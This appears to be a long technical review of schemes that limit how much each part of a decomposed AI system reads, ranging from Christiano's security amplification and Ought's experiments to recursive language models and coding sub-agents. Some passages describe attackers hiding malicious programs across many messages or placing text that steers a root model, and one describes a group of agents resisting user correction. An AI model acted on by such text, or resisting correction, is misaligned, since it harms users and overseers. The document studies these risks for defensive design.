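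Saunders added that designers may have to accept that such inputs exist and hope that they are hard to find or rarely work. In that case, small views may make the system less secure even though they make each agent more secure, because they make it harder for the system to notice a malicious input. A program spread over a thousand messages is recognizable only to someone who sees enough of them together.

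Christiano called the argument an intuition pump for why security amplification is probably harder than it looks. The argument makes it likely that a useful system has dangerous inputs, but it doesn't show that attackers could find them, and Christiano had aimed only to make them exponentially hard to find. He had also suggested that agents act partly at random so that an attacker can't dictate their exact sentences, which should disrupt an attack that needs many steps to go as planned. This protection is limited because the group must also complete long honest computations without mistakes, and whatever makes it reliable at those would also make it reliable at running the attacker's program.

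In *Challenges to Christiano’s capability amplification proposal* (2018), the alignment researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky raised a related worry that applies even without an attacker. Christiano had described to him people who each live for one day and pass around other people's phone numbers, none of whom knows the overall picture. Yudkowsky called this a "Chinese Room Bureaucracy", after John Searle's thought experiment about a man who answers questions in Chinese by following written rules, without understanding the language. The room may understand Chinese, but the man can't use it to order the food he likes. Yudkowsky argued that an agent's good values similarly affect only things the agent understands. If the group designs something using mathematics that no member can follow, no member can tell whether the design serves a good purpose.

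Christiano agreed that good parts don't guarantee a good whole, but he argued that a system becomes misaligned because something in it is optimising for the wrong thing. He hoped to start with weak agents that do no such optimisation internally and to combine them without introducing any. He thought the remaining disagreement was about how far people can break up intellectual work, and he wanted to settle it by experiment on simple tasks.

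### Why meta-execution can't work alone

In a note he later added to his 2016 post on security amplification, Christiano wrote that he still considered the basic approach plausible but now thought it clear that meta-execution could not work on its own. He gave no reason, but the most likely one is that people can't reliably break large intuitions into smaller ones. He had written in the same post that meta-execution is feasible only if they can, and he has since accepted Wei Dai's example of a translator who can't. In the prize thread he also mentioned a comment that had forced him to lower his goals for security amplification, though he said the scheme survived in a slightly different form. That form is probably the impoverished overseer, who keeps splitting tasks and gives up the skills that are lost when tasks are split.

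In *universality and security amplification*, Christiano described another difficulty, which no limit on reading would remove. Suppose one agent asks "What does the user want?" and receives a description of the user's values. It then asks "What behavior is best according to those values?" Both questions are short and seem harmless, but together they lead the group to optimise for its current guess about the user. The group may then resist correction, since the user might change the goal. Christiano concluded that the people in the system must be sensible and must also know which kinds of optimisation cause this resistance. He regarded identifying those kinds as an open theoretical problem.

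In a later exchange with Wei Dai, he suggested different wording for the second question: given my best guess about the user's values, what should I do? An agent answering this version can consider that the guess may be wrong and that it could learn more by asking the user. Wei Dai replied that the original example had confused both him and Saunders, and estimated that it had confused more than 80% of readers. Agents who see one short question at a time would be even less likely to notice the difference between the two wordings.

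## Ought's workspaces with a fresh worker for each action

Christiano's agents remember everything they have read. Ought wanted to run its design with people, whose memories nobody can record, so its taxonomy instead limits each worker to 15 minutes, and the next worker knows only what earlier workers wrote down. How much a single person reads then depends mainly on how much writing accumulates.

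### One workspace, many workers

A workspace is the page a worker sees. It holds a question, a body for notes and subquestions, and a space for the reply. Each subquestion gets its own workspace with the same layout. Every workspace has a budget, which workers divide among subquestions as in meta-execution, but here the budget counts calls to workers.

The 15-minute limit causes trouble when a worker has to wait for a reply. If her clock keeps running, the whole tree below her must finish within her 15 minutes. If it stops, she gets extra time to think while she waits. Ought preferred to stop the clock and replace her, so that one worker handles the workspace up to the first subquestion, another takes over when the reply arrives, and so on. The new worker doesn't know what the old one had in mind, but Ought thought this was probably acceptable if workers can leave notes. Follow-up questions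 also go to a new person, who answers from the old workspace.

Ought also suggested giving each worker 15 minutes for a single action. Opening a pointer is an action, so the next worker sees its contents, not the worker who chose to open it. Each expansion therefore uses one call to a worker, much as meta-execution uses one operation per view. If one worker instead handles everything between two subquestions, she can open as many pointers as she has time to read without using another call.

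Allowing each worker only one expansion limits how much a worker reads only if the opened text is hidden again before the next worker arrives.

### Patchwork, where users could unlock anything

In July 2018, Ought (2018) announced two open-source prototypes. Mosaic was a web app for building trees of questions and answers, and Patchwork was a command-line program for working out the foundations of later versions. At that point Ought had run only informal single-user tests.

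Ought's *Patchwork* shows the user a question, a scratchpad and the subquestions asked so far, with their answers behind locked pointers. The user can ask a subquestion, replace the scratchpad, unlock a pointer or reply. Unlocking a pointer creates a new page with the content visible. Patchwork is designed on the assumption that the same page always leads to the same action, so it can repeat a recorded action without a user's input.

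By December, Ought (2018) had a successor program called Affable. Ought engineer Derek Elkins used it to evaluate two small expressions in the lambda calculus, a minimal programming language, by answering questions step by step. The recorded actions were then enough to evaluate every other expression automatically, including some that loop forever. Workers with small views can therefore run any algorithm in practice as well as in theory, as long as someone already knows the algorithm.

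Patchwork had no budgets, so a user could unlock any number of pointers. With budgets, the program could have reused fewer actions, because the remaining budget would be part of what the user sees, and two pages that differed only in their budgets would count as different. Ought considered rounding the displayed budget to the nearest power of ten, or hiding it behind a pointer.

A Patchwork user at the root could also follow pointers down through the whole tree, because each workspace contained a pointer to its previous version and each answer came with a pointer to the workspace that produced it. Replacing the scratchpad hid the old notes, but users could still get them back.

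### Reading a book through notes

Ought stores the book as a chain of linked passages. Suppose there are 1,000 passages of 100 words each, and someone asks for a summary and supplies a pointer to the first one.

In an append-only workspace, workers can add text but never remove it. After $k$ expansions, the next worker sees $k$ passages. Using a fresh worker for each action doesn't reduce the amount of text, so the last worker has the full 100,000 words in front of her, as a single reader would. Each worker can read only 37 passages in her 15 minutes, so a human chain stalls about 4% of the way through. A chain of language models with GPT-5's context window would reach the end.

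Workspaces that allow overwriting avoid this pile-up if the visible part has a fixed size, which Ought wanted in every format so that a worker's behaviour would be a finite function. Suppose the notes hold at most $S$ bits and each passage at most $b$ bits. Worker $t$ receives the notes $N_{t-1}$ and the passage $P_t$, and writes new notes:

$$N_t = h(N_{t-1}, P_t)$$

Apart from the fixed question, each worker receives at most $S + b$ bits, however long the book is. With 200 words of notes, she sees 300 words, or 0.3% of the book, while the chain as a whole goes through all of it. The notes can't tell the next worker much about what came before, because $S$ bits have only $2^S$ possible values. In the language of information theory,

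$$I(N_t;\, P_1, \dots, P_t) \leq S$$

where $I$ is the information that the notes carry about all the passages so far.

Some questions need very little of this. One bit is enough to record whether a name has appeared yet, and ten bits can count the passages that mention it. Finding a contradiction between two passages is much harder, because the worker who reads the earlier one can't know which detail will matter. If the notes include pointers to the right places, workers can copy one passage into the notes, compare it with every later passage, and then repeat this for the next passage. That takes 499,500 comparisons, or about 125,000 hours at 15 minutes each.

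Pointers in the notes also weaken the limit. A pointer takes only a few characters, but the next worker can open it and read the old text. The bound of $S$ bits therefore covers only what she learns from the notes, and anything she opens counts as a new message.

Subquestions can keep the view just as small in an append-only workspace. A worker opens the first passage and asks someone else to summarise the book from the second passage on. That person opens the second passage and asks for a summary from the third on, and so on to the end. If summaries are limited to 200 words, each workspace contains one passage and one summary, again 300 words besides the question. The information now travels from the end of the book to the beginning, in replies instead of notes.

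### Limiting the worker or the chain

Whether to limit the worker or the chain depends on what the limit is for. If it is meant to protect people from corrupting messages, it should apply to each worker, because she can react only to what she reads. It should cover her notes as well as her passage. Christiano's fairly safe figure of 10⁸ possible inputs allows 26 bits for both together, enough for one word of notes and one word of text, each from a list of about 8,000, which is too little for anyone to read a novel sensibly.

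With 200 words of notes, the protection is weaker. Suppose the persuasive 500-word argument from earlier covers five passages. The worker who opens the fifth sees only 100 words of it, but she also has notes on the other 400. Summarising may break the argument if it depends on exact wording, but if it depends on ideas, careful note-takers will pass it on, and better notes will preserve more of it.

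A limit on the chain of workers instead controls how much of the data the workspace's answer can depend on. A thousand workers with bounded notes can together go through a whole book, even though no worker sees all of it. A cap on the total number of actions can prevent this, since with 100 calls the workspace can open at most 100 passages. But such a cap does little for the safety of the person who reads the hundredth passage, so for Christiano's purposes the limit should apply to each worker.

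### A bug that survived 41 players

Ought tested a chain of this kind with programmers in late 2018, as Goldhaber and Evans describe in *Solving Math Problems by Relay*. The 103 volunteers attempted 40 mathematical programming puzzles. Each player worked for ten minutes, then passed a shared document and the code to someone new. They solved four of the puzzles.

This result is less bad than it sounds, because the 48 hours of total work averaged only 72 minutes per puzzle, and one of these players working alone would have needed 20 to 90 minutes. Some players couldn't have solved the puzzles alone. The experiment is therefore weak evidence about whether chains can do this kind of work with more time and practice, but it does show what goes wrong with the notes.

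The rules limited time but not the length of the notes. One player remembered opening ten-page documents with no clear next step, and sometimes needed the full ten minutes just to read them. He made the most progress when the notes named a task he could do without understanding the puzzle, such as writing a fast test for prime numbers.

The longest chain had 41 players, who worked for nearly seven hours in total. One wrong line of code was still there at the end. Finding such a bug often means understanding both the puzzle and the program, and each player's ten minutes was too short for that.

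### From 90 seconds to 400 characters

Ought used Mosaic to test trees instead of chains. In late 2018 it ran seven one-hour sessions, mostly on reading comprehension questions from the SAT, an American college admissions test. Each session had seven to ten participants from OpenAI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and similar organisations.

In early internal tests, Ought asked people not to expand too many pointers. It later dropped this rule to make participation simpler and let people do anything the software allowed. The main limit was time, usually 90 seconds per workspace, which made people frantic. Ought came to prefer limits on text, such as 400 characters of input and 400 of output.

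A limit of 400 characters is about 67 words, at six characters a word. If the limit counts everything that enters a workspace, it closes the loophole in meta-execution, where an agent with few views could have its children copy out what they read. Because the limit applies to the workspace, a series of fresh workers can't get around it either. But 67 words is still more than the 38 that Saunders matched to 10³⁰ inputs.

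Questions that take one person five to ten minutes took at least one to two hours in a tree, so participants finished only a few. To save time, Ought added "oracles", users with full background information who answer the less interesting subquestions directly. A tree with oracles can show whether workers with small views can do the remaining steps, but not whether they can do the whole task.

In 2019 Ought switched from having workers produce answers to having them judge answers. Ought's *What we do and why* (2019) describes judges who could read at most 650 characters and had to decide what an album review said. Two experts had read the full review, and one was trying to mislead the judge. The judge could ask up to six questions, and each question started a new contest with a new judge. Ought had not yet shown that this worked reliably. One tree grew to 42 subquestions and 195 assignments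 among 22 people, and its root question still had no answer after more than two months.

### Judging an argument one step at a time

A simpler experiment gives the clearest numbers. In *Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time*, Ought (2020) had experts read Roger Ebert's film reviews and write claims about them that were very probably true or very probably false. For each claim, one expert built a supporting argument, and another added quotes to undermine it. Judges saw a single step, such as whether certain quotes supported a subclaim, and estimated how likely it was to hold. They read 400 to 600 characters, while a full review might have 5,000.

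At least four people judged each step, and Ought accepted a claim only if every step in its argument passed. It collected 2,722 judgements. The table shows its best results for three versions of each argument, chosen to keep false claims from passing.

| What the argument contained | True claims accepted | False claims accepted | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| The claim alone | 2 of 25 | 0 of 26 | 55% |
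| The claim and quotes | 9 of 25 | 2 of 26 | 65% |
| The claim, subclaims and quotes | 10 of 24 | 1 of 25 | 69% |

Rejecting every claim would have scored 51%. Judges who saw only the claim had to guess, but they appear to score slightly above 51% because Ought chose the passing marks after seeing the data. That choice also raised the scores in the other two rows. With different settings, accuracy for the longest arguments fell to 59% or 55%. The experiment also couldn't show that adding subclaims helped. Partial views probably let judges catch some bad arguments, but there is little evidence for this, and more than half of the true claims failed.

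The mistakes show how seeing only a small part of a text can mislead a worker. One false claim was that a film was about high-school activists. The supporting quotes referred to the characters as "kids" and "brats", which suggested teenagers. The rest of the review made it clear that they were adults, but the evidence was too scattered for any 200-character quote to correct the impression. Someone who read the full review would be very unlikely to make this mistake. Part of the problem was that the opposing expert could reply only with quotes, and Ought proposed letting these experts state objections in their own words.

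Keeping workers fresh was also difficult. The longest arguments received about 32 judgements each, so Ought would have needed about 32 people for each one to keep anyone from seeing two steps. Many participants judged several steps of the same argument. Ought asked them whether they already knew something relevant and discarded the judgement if they said yes, but this depended on people noticing and saying so.

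### The "reflect" command

Ought proposed the "reflect" command for failures that no single worker sees enough of to recognise, like the bug in the 41-player chain. The command gives a worker a pointer to the tree of workspaces. The worker can then ask others to examine the tree, for instance to find out how much budget each part used or whether anyone searched through more than a million options.

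The tree can also include the workspaces above hers. A worker who has calculated an area but doesn't know which unit her parent wants can have someone look at the parent's workspace and learn that the answer should be in square metres. She then doesn't need to ask her parent, but this also removes the other safeguard, because a child that once held only a few pointers can now reach its parent's notes and its siblings' work. When the pointer covers the entire computation, only the cap on expansion limits what the worker reads.

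In the example with 1,111 messages, every worker who uses "reflect" could then open any message, including one that an attacker wrote for a distant part of the tree. Under Patchwork's rules, a user could open all of them, given enough time. A workspace limited to 400 characters couldn't hold even one 100-word message, so its workers would have to rely on shorter summaries from others.

Ought doubted that a group of workers who each see so little could make sense of a large computation. Understanding the tree is itself a large problem, and splitting it up is probably hard for the same reasons the original problem was hard. A group that could understand the tree could use that ability to repair its other failures, but it may need to be good at splitting problems before it can understand the tree at all.

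Some checks avoid this difficulty because no worker needs to see much of the tree. For example, workers can find the largest search in a tree if each one compares a few numbers and passes on the biggest. Most of Ought's examples are of this kind. The difficulty remains when looking for a program hidden in a thousand harmless steps, because any short summary of a step might omit the detail that reveals the program.

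Someone outside the tree can also inspect the whole computation. Ought later published ICE, a debugger for programs that combine many calls to language models. It also built Elicit, a research assistant that *AMA* describes as an implementation of factored cognition, Ought's term for splitting thinking into small, mostly independent tasks.

Patchwork had a weak form of "reflect" that let users pass around and examine workspaces, but the workspaces didn't show which pointers anyone had unlocked. A reviewer could therefore see what a worker asked and replied, but not everything the worker had read beforehand. Ought thought it would probably have to store every page that users had seen and make this history available through a pointer too.

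## Recursive language models that truncate what the root model prints

Ought kept a long text behind pointers and let its workers open one piece at a time. The recursive language models that Zhang and colleagues introduced in December 2025 work similarly, with a program variable as the pointer. The variable holds the prompt outside the root model's context window, and the root can read parts of the prompt only by writing code that prints them. The system truncates long printouts, which gives the root a kind of expansion budget. The truncation is meant to keep the model accurate on very long prompts, though, and it doesn't guarantee that the root sees only a small part of the prompt.

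Yang and colleagues use the same name for their system, described earlier, but in that system each copy of the model reads everything in its own context.

### How the loop works

Zhang and colleagues give the root a Python session that runs its code and remembers the variables afterwards. At the start, one variable holds the prompt, and one function lets the code call another model. The root receives only a short description of the prompt, such as its length, its opening and how to reach the rest. It then repeats three steps:

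1. The root writes code, for example to search the prompt for a name or cut it into slices.
2. The session runs the code, which may call models on the slices and store their replies in variables.
3. The system adds the code to the root's history, along with a short description of what the code printed, such as its length and first lines.

The loop ends when the code marks a variable as the final answer, so the root can return an answer it has never read. In one run, the answer was a list of 10,731 pairs of user numbers, and the root printed five of them.

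If the prompt is a book, the root model can write a loop that splits it into ten parts, runs a model on each part with the same question, and runs one more model to combine the ten answers. The root doesn't have to read the parts or the answers.

Children's replies are stored in variables, so the root sees them only if it prints them, and the truncation applies to everything it prints. Meta-execution's budget did not stop an agent with few views from having its children copy what they had read into their replies. A child in a recursive language model can still copy a million words into its reply, but if the root prints that reply, it sees only the start on each turn.

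The description of the prompt that the root model receives also needs a limit, because it can grow with the data. If the prompt is a list of documents, the description includes the length of each one. *RLM System Prompts and Parsing Utilities for the REPL Environment*, a file of prompts adapted from the released code, limits this to the first 100 lengths and a count of the rest.

Zhang and colleagues call this loop Algorithm 1 and compare it with a similar Algorithm 2. Both have code, a search tool and helper models, but Algorithm 2 first puts the whole prompt into the root's window and summarises when the window overflows. Algorithm 2's root must write out the final answer itself, so the answer can't be longer than the window. It must also write out each request to a helper. In Algorithm 1, the code makes the requests, so a short loop can send thousands of them, even one for every pair of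 lines in the prompt.

The important difference for what the root sees is where the prompt goes. Under Algorithm 2, if the prompt fits in the root's window, the root reads all of it before making its first choice.

One baseline in the paper, a model that can run code and call helpers but gets the prompt directly, comes close to Algorithm 2. With GPT-5 it scored 40.0 on OOLONG, the earlier task in which nearly every line matters, while the recursive model scored 56.0. On OOLONG-Pairs, which asks for every pair of users that meets some condition, the scores were 28.4 and 58.0. On BrowseComp-Plus, where a few documents out of 1,000 contain the answer, the prompt didn't fit in the context window and the baseline scored zero.

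### The root can read one windowful

Zhang and colleagues note that if the system trims each turn to $c$ tokens, a window of $K$ tokens has room for at most $K/c$ turns. Strictly, this is the number of full turns, since shorter turns leave room for more of them. The total is the same either way:

$$\text{full turns} \leq \frac{K}{c}, \qquad \text{tokens seen} \leq \frac{K}{c} \times c = K$$

A lower truncation limit makes the root model read in smaller portions, but over a whole run it can still read about one context window of text. The history only grows, so the root can still see all of that text at the end. The actual amount is slightly less than a full window because the window also has to hold the instructions and the root's code.

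For GPT-5, $K$ is 272,000. As an illustration, the table uses $c$ = 2,000 (about 1,500 words a turn), which gives the root up to 136 full turns.

| Test | Prompt length in tokens | Largest share the root can see | Turns needed to print it all |
|---|---|---|---|
| OOLONG-Pairs | 32,000 | 100% | 16 |
| OOLONG | 131,000 | 100% | 66 |
| CodeQA, longest prompt | 4.2 million | 6.5% | 2,100 |
| BrowseComp-Plus | 6 to 11 million | 2.5% to 4.5% | 3,000 to 5,500 |

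The budget doesn't stop the root from reading everything on the two OOLONG tests, and it wouldn't in the example tree of 1,111 messages, which the root could print in 74 turns. The budget restricts what the root can read only when the prompt is much longer than the window, and this restriction weakens as windows grow. A model with a window of a million tokens, such as Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, could see between 9% and 17% of BrowseComp-Plus.

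A designer can also lift the limit without a larger window. Zhang and colleagues mention that a variable could hold the root's own history. *Recursive Language Models (RLMs)*, the guide they publish with their code, describes an option that summarises the history automatically. With it on, the root can work through a prompt of any length, like the workers who passed notes along a chain. Another option keeps earlier prompts and histories as variables for later calls, which adds old conversations to the root's reachable set.

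### The length of a printout

Algorithm 1 doesn't specify a value for $c$. In their experiments, Zhang and colleagues truncated printouts "to prevent overflowing the context too quickly". Their prompt for a root without helpers includes an example that prints the first 10,000 characters of the input, about 2,200 tokens, so they presumably didn't expect truncation to remove most of that. The changes listed for *lm repl*, a package built on version 0.1.1 of the released code, include an adjustable truncation limit, which suggests that the original didn't have one.

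The AI company Prime Intellect (2026), in *Recursive Language Models: the paradigm of 2026*, described another version, which by default shows the root at most 8,192 characters per turn. The company chose a limit so that the root would have to use code and helpers. But one OOLONG-Pairs prompt that Zhang and colleagues describe in detail has 76,803 characters, so a root with this limit could print all of it in ten turns.

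The other version is *RLM* in DSPy, a library for building programs out of model calls. By default it allows 10,000 characters per printout, 20 turns and 50 calls to helpers. The printout and turn limits together cap the root's lifetime intake at 200,000 printed characters, about 33,000 words, however large the model's window is. The cap excludes some extra text, such as variable previews and error messages. Within it, the root could read 333 messages of the example tree, or 30%.

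That is still enough to print the 76,803-character prompt in eight turns. An OOLONG prompt with 3,182 questions would be roughly 310,000 characters long, so the root could read about two-thirds of it. On BrowseComp-Plus it could read less than 1%. Users can change all three numbers. If a user cut printouts to 1,000 characters and kept the 20 turns, the root could read 3% of the example tree.

DSPy's third limit, 50 calls, controls cost but hardly affects what the root sees, because the replies go into variables. A root that runs out of calls gets an error message and has to finish in plain Python.

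### Helpers can read more than the root

In the standard setup, each helper is an ordinary model, and the text that the root's code sends it goes into its window without being truncated. Zhang and colleagues tell the root that a helper can take about 500,000 characters and encourage it to send a lot at once. At six characters a word, 500,000 characters cover 833 of the 1,111 messages, or 75% of the tree. If the whole prompt fits in a helper's window, the root can send it with one line of code.

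A helper sees all of its text at once and can't reach anything else, because it has no session and no variables to open. The root can reach the entire prompt but sees it in small portions, so only the root has anything like an expansion budget. To protect every node, a designer would also have to limit the length of each request to a helper.

Zhang and colleagues also give the root instructions that an isolated node would never get. They warn it that it will see only truncated output, but ask it to "explicitly look through the entire context" before it answers. They probably mean it should do this with code and helpers, since their examples work that way, but a root that printed the whole prompt would also be following the instruction.

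Even a root that prints very little can be exposed to hostile text. Its initial description of the prompt may include the first words, so anyone who controls the opening can address the root directly. Someone who controls a passage in the middle can fill it with words the root is likely to search for, so that searches return it. A 2,000-token limit leaves room for three of the persuasive 500-word arguments from the earlier example. Agents that store untrusted data in variables to keep a model from seeing it need a stricter rule than truncation.

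If such text misleads the root model, the result can be worse than a wrong answer, because the system runs the code that the root writes. By default, the released package runs this code on the same machine as the main program. The researchers consider this reasonable for simple benchmarks but warn that it can cause problems if malicious users can influence the prompts. The package can also run the code on isolated machines in the cloud. DSPy runs the code in a sandbox without access to files or the network.

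### What roots read in practice

In the published runs, roots read much less than they could. In one BrowseComp-Plus run, the question described a festival named after a vegetable stew and asked who won its beauty pageant in a certain year. The prompt held 8.3 million tokens, and GPT-5's window could fit 3.3% of them. The root first searched all 1,000 documents for nine words, such as "dinengdeng" and "bagoong", and printed up to five excerpts of about 800 characters for each word. That comes to at most about 36,000 characters, or about 0.1% of the prompt. One excerpt pointed to the right document. The root sent that document to a helper, checked the answer with two more calls, and answered correctly. The run cost eight cents.

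The words "dinengdeng" and "bagoong" weren't in the question. GPT-5 recognised the dish from the description, so it could find the document without reading the others. A root without that knowledge would have had to search for vaguer words, such as "festival", and read more of the results.

In the run on the 76,803-character prompt, the root was Qwen3-Coder, an open model. It printed the first 500 characters and the first ten lines, then had helpers label the 787 questions in the prompt in batches of 100. Its code built the full list of pairs from these labels and stored this answer in a variable, but the root didn't return it. Instead, it checked the list and repeated the whole process several times, then wrote out a different answer itself, which was wrong. Zhang and colleagues blame the prompt, which they hadn't tuned for this model, and the model's lack of training for the task.

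### Scores with and without helpers

Zhang and colleagues later tested deeper recursion. At depth 0 the root has code but no helpers. At depth 1 its helpers are ordinary models, and at depths 2 and 3 they can be recursive models with their own sessions. The root was GPT-5, and the calls below it went to the smaller GPT-5-mini.

| GPT-5 setup | CodeQA | BrowseComp-Plus | OOLONG | OOLONG-Pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
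| Plain model | 24.0 | 0.0 | 44.0 | 0.1 |
| Depth 0 | 58.0 | 88.0 | 36.0 | 43.9 |
| Depth 1 | 62.0 | 91.3 | 56.0 | 58.0 |
| Depth 2 | 66.0 | 92.0 | 56.5 | 65.5 |
| Depth 3 | 58.0 | 92.0 | 58.0 | 76.0 |

The plain model's scores on the first two tests are low partly because some or all of the prompts didn't fit into its window.

At depth 0, one node works without helpers and opens slices of the text itself. On BrowseComp-Plus, a single model that could see at most 4.5% of the documents answered 88% of the questions correctly. Adding helpers raised this to 91.3%, a difference of five questions out of 150. But the root's code had access to all the documents, and a keyword search can go through millions of tokens and return a few lines. In effect, the search is a child node that reads everything and gives a short reply. The result therefore shows that a node can find a few facts in a huge text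 it has mostly not read, but not that it can judge the text as a whole.

OOLONG is a better test of that, since the root has to classify the question in each line and then compare totals, which code can't do by searching for words. Without helpers, the root resorted to keyword rules on tests of this kind, and its OOLONG score of 36.0 was below the plain model's 44.0. The limit on reading doesn't explain the low score, because the root could have printed all 131,000 tokens and read them as the plain model did. With helpers to label the lines, the score rose by 20 points.

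On OOLONG-Pairs, code made a large difference even without helpers. The plain model has to write out thousands of pairs without a mistake, while a root with code can label the users and build the list with a loop. This probably explains much of the jump from 0.1 to 43.9. The test doesn't show what a node can do with a partial view, because the whole prompt fits in the context window and the root could read it.

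OOLONG-Pairs is also the only test on which each extra level clearly helped GPT-5, and it has just 20 questions. GPT-5's CodeQA score fell from 66.0 at depth 2 to 58.0 at depth 3. Qwen3-Coder did worse on some tests as depth increased. Its OOLONG score rose from 43.5 at depth 0 to 48.0 at depth 1, then dropped to 26.0 at depth 2 and was 32.0 at depth 3. Zhang and colleagues found that this model often makes syntax errors, and giving helpers their own sessions lets them make the same errors.

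Keeping most of the text out of the window can save money. On BrowseComp-Plus, the recursive model cost 44 cents a question on average at depth 0 and 99 cents at depth 1. Zhang and colleagues estimated that feeding all the documents to GPT-5-mini would cost between $1.50 and $2.75, if they fit in its window. On the shorter OOLONG prompts, depth 1 cost 43 cents, about three times as much as the plain model. Costs varied widely because in some runs the model had trouble finding an answer and kept going.

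### When the root is told to do no reasoning

In another experiment, the root delegated nearly everything. The experiment used LongCoT-mini, a set of problems in which later steps need the answers to earlier ones. GPT-5.2 solved 38.7% of the problems on its own and 50.6% as a recursive model, but its score on the mathematics problems fell from 26.0% to 5.6%.

Zhang and colleagues then gave the root detailed hints to split each problem into self-contained questions, send every question to a helper, check the answers, and do no mathematics itself. This raised the overall score to 65.6% and the mathematics score to 32.0%. Similar hints lowered the plain model's overall score to 28.6%, so the hints helped only the model that could delegate.

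A helper in this setup gets one question and the checked answers that question depends on, much like a child in HCH. The exception is the helper that plans the split, which the root gives the full text of the problem and asks to list the parts. LongCoT-mini therefore tests whether nodes can solve small parts after one of them has read the whole problem, but not whether they can find the parts without any node reading the whole problem.

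### Replications on other models

The gains depend heavily on the model. *Think, But Don't Overthink* (Wang, 2026) tested two open models, DeepSeek v3.2 and Kimi K2, with one run of 20 questions per setup. Both plain models scored perfectly on one test, which was to find a single item in a long text.

| Setup | DeepSeek, single item | Kimi, single item | DeepSeek, OOLONG | Kimi, OOLONG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
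| Plain model | 100.0 | 100.0 | 0.0 | 86.6 |
| Depth 1 | 85.0 | 90.0 | 42.1 | 60.0 |
| Depth 2 | 70.0 | 90.0 | 33.7 | 55.0 |

DeepSeek's rise from 0 to 42.1 is weak evidence that the method improved its reading. Wang notes that in an early run where plain DeepSeek scored 0 out of 20, it had found the answers but lost the points because it wrote long explanations instead of using the required format. Kimi started from a high score and lost more than 26 points. Wang's OOLONG prompts had at most 65,536 tokens, and a model that can read such a prompt well has little to gain from a system that hides it.

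Some failures came from the extra machinery, as when Kimi returned lines of code instead of an answer. Another failure is more relevant to nodes that see little. When DeepSeek, at depth 2, had to find the "magic numbers" mentioned in a text, it instead listed the magic numbers of nuclear physics. A model with the text in front of it would be less likely to answer from memory. On this test, DeepSeek's average time per question rose from 3.6 seconds for the plain model to 344.5 seconds at depth 2.

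Prime Intellect tested its own version with GPT-5-mini, using 50 runs per test. The recursive setup raised scores on most tests but clearly lowered them on mathematics, where the plain model could already run Python. On a web research test, it did worse than the plain model until the researchers told it to divide the question among helpers. They concluded that current models use the system poorly and expected training to fix this.

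For that test, Prime Intellect gave the search tools only to the helpers. A single web page can run to tens of thousands of tokens, and it enters the root's window only if a helper passes it on and the root prints it. This restricts the root more than truncating its printed output does, because the root can't open a page itself. But the user's question goes directly into the root's window, so the system hides only data supplied separately.

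### Sub-agents in coding systems

Coding agents have adopted some of the same methods. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, can give a task to a sub-agent with its own context. The main agent has to write out each task, as in Algorithm 2. Zhang and colleagues tested Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.1 (2025) and the open-source agent OpenCode with GPT-5. Each agent got the prompt either directly or as a searchable file.

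| Agent | BrowseComp-Plus, direct | BrowseComp-Plus, file | OOLONG-Pairs, direct | OOLONG-Pairs, file |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 0.0 | 84.0 | 0.1 | 6.5 |
| OpenCode | 0.0 | 94.0 | 3.1 | 4.8 |

OpenCode scored 94.0 on BrowseComp-Plus, higher than any recursive model. A searchable file works as well as a variable for finding a few facts in a large collection. On OOLONG-Pairs, both agents did badly even with a file, while GPT-5 as a recursive model scored 43.9 without any helpers.

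Coding agents also cut long output. *Grounded Output Truncation Module*, part of a coding agent called Hematite, keeps the beginning and end of a long output and removes the middle. Its developers took the pattern from Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Keeping the end helps a programmer because it often contains the error message. But the rule limits each output separately, and an agent can print the missing lines with another command.

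During long tasks, these agents summarise their context at regular intervals and continue from the summary. Prime Intellect describes the result as a succession of agents connected by a prompt and a set of files. This resembles Ought's chain of workers and has the same gap, because every agent can still open the files.

Some research systems keep a parent's view small while giving its children a large one. In a method called context folding, a parent agent can start a child branch that, unlike a child in HCH, retains everything the parent has seen so far. When the branch ends, only a summary of it stays in the parent's window. This saves space for the parent but doesn't protect the child from anything the parent has read.

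Newer designs leave more of these choices to the model. Prime Intellect's *Prime Agent* is a coding agent based on recursive language models, and its developers criticise fixed sub-agents and automatic summaries as leftovers from weaker models. A model that manages its own context may read more efficiently, but it also decides how much to open.

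## Distributed computing with a fixed number of remote reads per machine

In one model of distributed computing, each machine chooses what to read but can make only a fixed number of reads. The model describes data centres, where a dataset such as a map of links between web pages is too big for one machine, so many machines each work on a small part. Because the definition caps the number of reads, researchers can prove how many steps a group of machines needs.

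### Fixed messages and adaptive reads

The older model, massively parallel computation, is an abstraction of software such as MapReduce and Spark. Each machine can store $S$ items, where $S$ is much smaller than the input size $n$. In each round, a machine computes on the messages it has received and then sends new ones, which arrive at the start of the next round. It can send and receive at most $S$ items per round. It can't request data during a round, so the data it receives for that round is fixed before the round starts.

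*Massively Parallel Computation via Remote Memory Access* (Behnezhad, Dhulipala and colleagues, 2019) relaxed this rule. In its adaptive model, all messages from one round go into a shared store, which every machine can read in the next round. Each machine gets about $S$ reads and can use the result of each read to choose the next. If a machine reads item 5 and finds the number 912, it can read item 912 next, so it can follow a chain of about $S$ pointers in a single round.

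The fixed number of reads is an expansion budget without the gaps that a cap on views had in meta-execution, because each read returns an item of small fixed size and results from other machines also count as reads. However, the budget is the only limit on what a machine can see. Every machine knows the labels of all the input items, so its reachable set at the start is the entire input, while a node in HCH can open only the pointers it holds.

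Like messages in meta-execution, the store can't change during a round. Machines write their results to a new store for the next round, so if a machine fails, another can redo its work from the same data.

### One machine and a billion items

Suppose the input has a billion items and $S$ is the square root of that, about 31,600. It takes about 31,600 machines to hold the input, and together they can read all of it in one round, but a single machine reads only about 0.003% of it per round. On suitable hardware a remote read takes one to three microseconds, so a machine can make all its reads for a round one after another in less than a tenth of a second.

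To read the whole input, one machine would need about 31,600 rounds, and other machines would have to keep copying the input into each new store. Even then, it could not hold the whole input at once, because its memory has room for only $S$ items. Like Ought's workers with their bounded notes, it would have to summarise what it read and discard the details. The model therefore limits how much a machine can see at once and how much it can read per round. It limits the total a machine reads only if the number of rounds is small; after three rounds, for example, a machine has read at most 0.01% of the input.

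### One long cycle or two shorter ones

One problem that shows what adaptive reads add is deciding whether a graph is one cycle with $n$ vertices or two cycles with $n/2$ vertices each. A small piece of the graph doesn't help the machines decide, because it looks like a line of vertices in both cases.

In the older model, each vertex can learn which vertex is two steps away, then four, then eight, so getting around a cycle of a billion vertices takes about 30 doublings. Researchers widely believe that the number of rounds must grow in proportion to $\log n$. Lecture notes from Columbia University state this conjecture for machines of the size used here, $S = \sqrt{n}$.

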